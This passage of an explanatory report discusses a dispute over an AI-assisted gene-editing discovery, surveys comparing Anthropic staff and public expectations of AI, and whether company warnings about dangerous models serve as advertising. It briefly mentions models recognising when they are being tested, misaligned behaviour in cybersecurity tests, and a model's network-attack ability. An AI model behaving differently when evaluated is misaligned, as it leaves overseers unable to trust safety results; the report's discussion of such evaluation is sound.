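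Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, that its biology team could not see them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. It had also acknowledged that earlier researchers had identified the enzyme, and claimed only to have recognised that the repeating pattern beside it was part of a new system, as NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* explains.

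The two accounts are largely compatible. Mestre's work was unpublished, so Anthropic could honestly have known of no earlier publication, and two groups searching similar data can find the same thing. There is no established evidence that Mestre's drafts reached the model. But the dispute changed what a careful reader should believe about Claude. In late September, the reader might have concluded that an AI had independently discovered a gene editor. By October, a fairer summary was that agents under expert direction had quickly found a promising pattern, which another group said it already knew and whose function was still unknown. The result is still impressive, since Anthropic said this kind of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks or months.

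The academics could correct the biology because they knew the field, but they could not establish how much the agents had done alone, which would require Anthropic to publish the full prompts and the agents' records. Mestre could help settle who was first by releasing dated drafts.

### What people believe about AI

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 16 October 2026) compared a survey of Anthropic staff with one of US adults. It found that 91% of the staff who responded, but only 39% of US adults, expected that AI "will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030". Anthropic polled 1,334 of its staff between 9 and 12 August. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults between 11 and 23 August and weighted their answers to represent the country. The figure for US adults was 44% in another Morning Consult survey, of 7,613 adults in September, according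 to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*.

The researchers reported what people thought AI would be *able* to do, but NDTV wrote in its opening sentence that staff expected AI "to make" a Nobel-level discovery, which is a stronger prediction. People may also disagree about what counts as Nobel-level.

The two groups were much closer on what AI could already do. About a quarter of each thought that a current system could design, conduct and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional, according to the Italian site TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*. Nine in ten staff expected AI to be able to do this by 2027, against 38% of the public. Depending on the task, between 19% and 40% of the public thought AI would never be able to do it, compared with at most 2% of staff.

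The gap may partly reflect staff's greater access to AI. They get larger budgets for AI tools and often try unreleased models, as IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查* notes. Access probably isn't the whole explanation, because staff and the public rate current AI similarly. Staff may also expect faster progress because they have watched successive models improve, or because they work for a company whose value depends on such expectations. People who expect rapid progress may also be more likely to join the company. The similar ratings of current AI don't show that either group is right, because a quarter of each could be mistaken about what current systems can do.

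Independent polls also find a gap between insiders and the public, but they mostly measure hopes and fears. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center described a "night and day" difference between an apprehensive public and optimistic AI experts. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a national poll from April 2025, found that Americans had mixed feelings about AI's effects on society and thought businesses and the government were not doing enough. Neither poll tests the 91% and 39% figures.

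Forecasts by outside experts are closer in subject. *Introducing LEAP*, which presents a panel of experts who make repeated forecasts about AI, reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI would outcompete any human software engineer and independently develop new cures for cancer. That scenario requires much more than one Nobel-level discovery, so 23% and 91% are answers to different questions. One reader argued that the summary had misreported what the experts were asked.

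An experiment could show whether a system card, a warning or an outside audit changes people's minds, which polls like these can't. Researchers might randomly assign people to read a company's launch page, the relevant part of its system card, or that part with an outside evaluator's caveats. For Mythos Preview, they could then ask whether the model could break into a well-defended network, a question to which the correct answer in April 2026 was that nobody knew. To test whether cooperation itself makes a difference, they could present identical facts as coming from the company alone or from the company and an independent evaluator.

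Such an experiment should measure trust separately from understanding, because one can rise while the other falls. A person who learns that a model often recognises when it is being tested understands its safety results better and may have good reason to trust them less. A reassuring audit label could increase trust while reducing understanding if people took it as proof of safety without learning what the auditor had checked.

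### Whether warnings are a form of advertising

When a company warns that its model is dangerous, it also advertises how capable the model is. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as too powerful for general release, which is also a strong endorsement for a security product. Warnings can also influence the law in a large developer's favour, as the FTC's chairman suspected, since strict rules may cost a large developer less than they cost a small one.

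However, a warning can be good for business and still be true. AISI's tests in April supported part of what Anthropic had said about Mythos Preview's hacking ability. *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, points out that the tests also undercut the most extreme fears, because the model had attacked only simplified networks. If Anthropic had said nothing, companies with weak defences would have had less reason to strengthen them, and outsiders would have had no claim to check.

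Some of the warnings companies publish are also unlikely to help sell their models. In its September system card, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Its November caution about evaluation awareness also weakened its safety claims. Only four of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index published their risk tests, and more would probably have done so if publishing risks reliably helped sell models.

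The charge is more convincing about which dangers companies choose to emphasise. A model sounds powerful if it can take over a corporate network and broken if it gives voters the wrong registration deadline, although far more people may encounter the second problem. Outsiders usually cannot establish why a company issued a warning, so it makes more sense to judge the evidence that comes with it. A company provides useful evidence, even if it also hopes to win customers, when it reports how often its model failed as well as succeeded and lets an outside evaluator publish the results of the same test.
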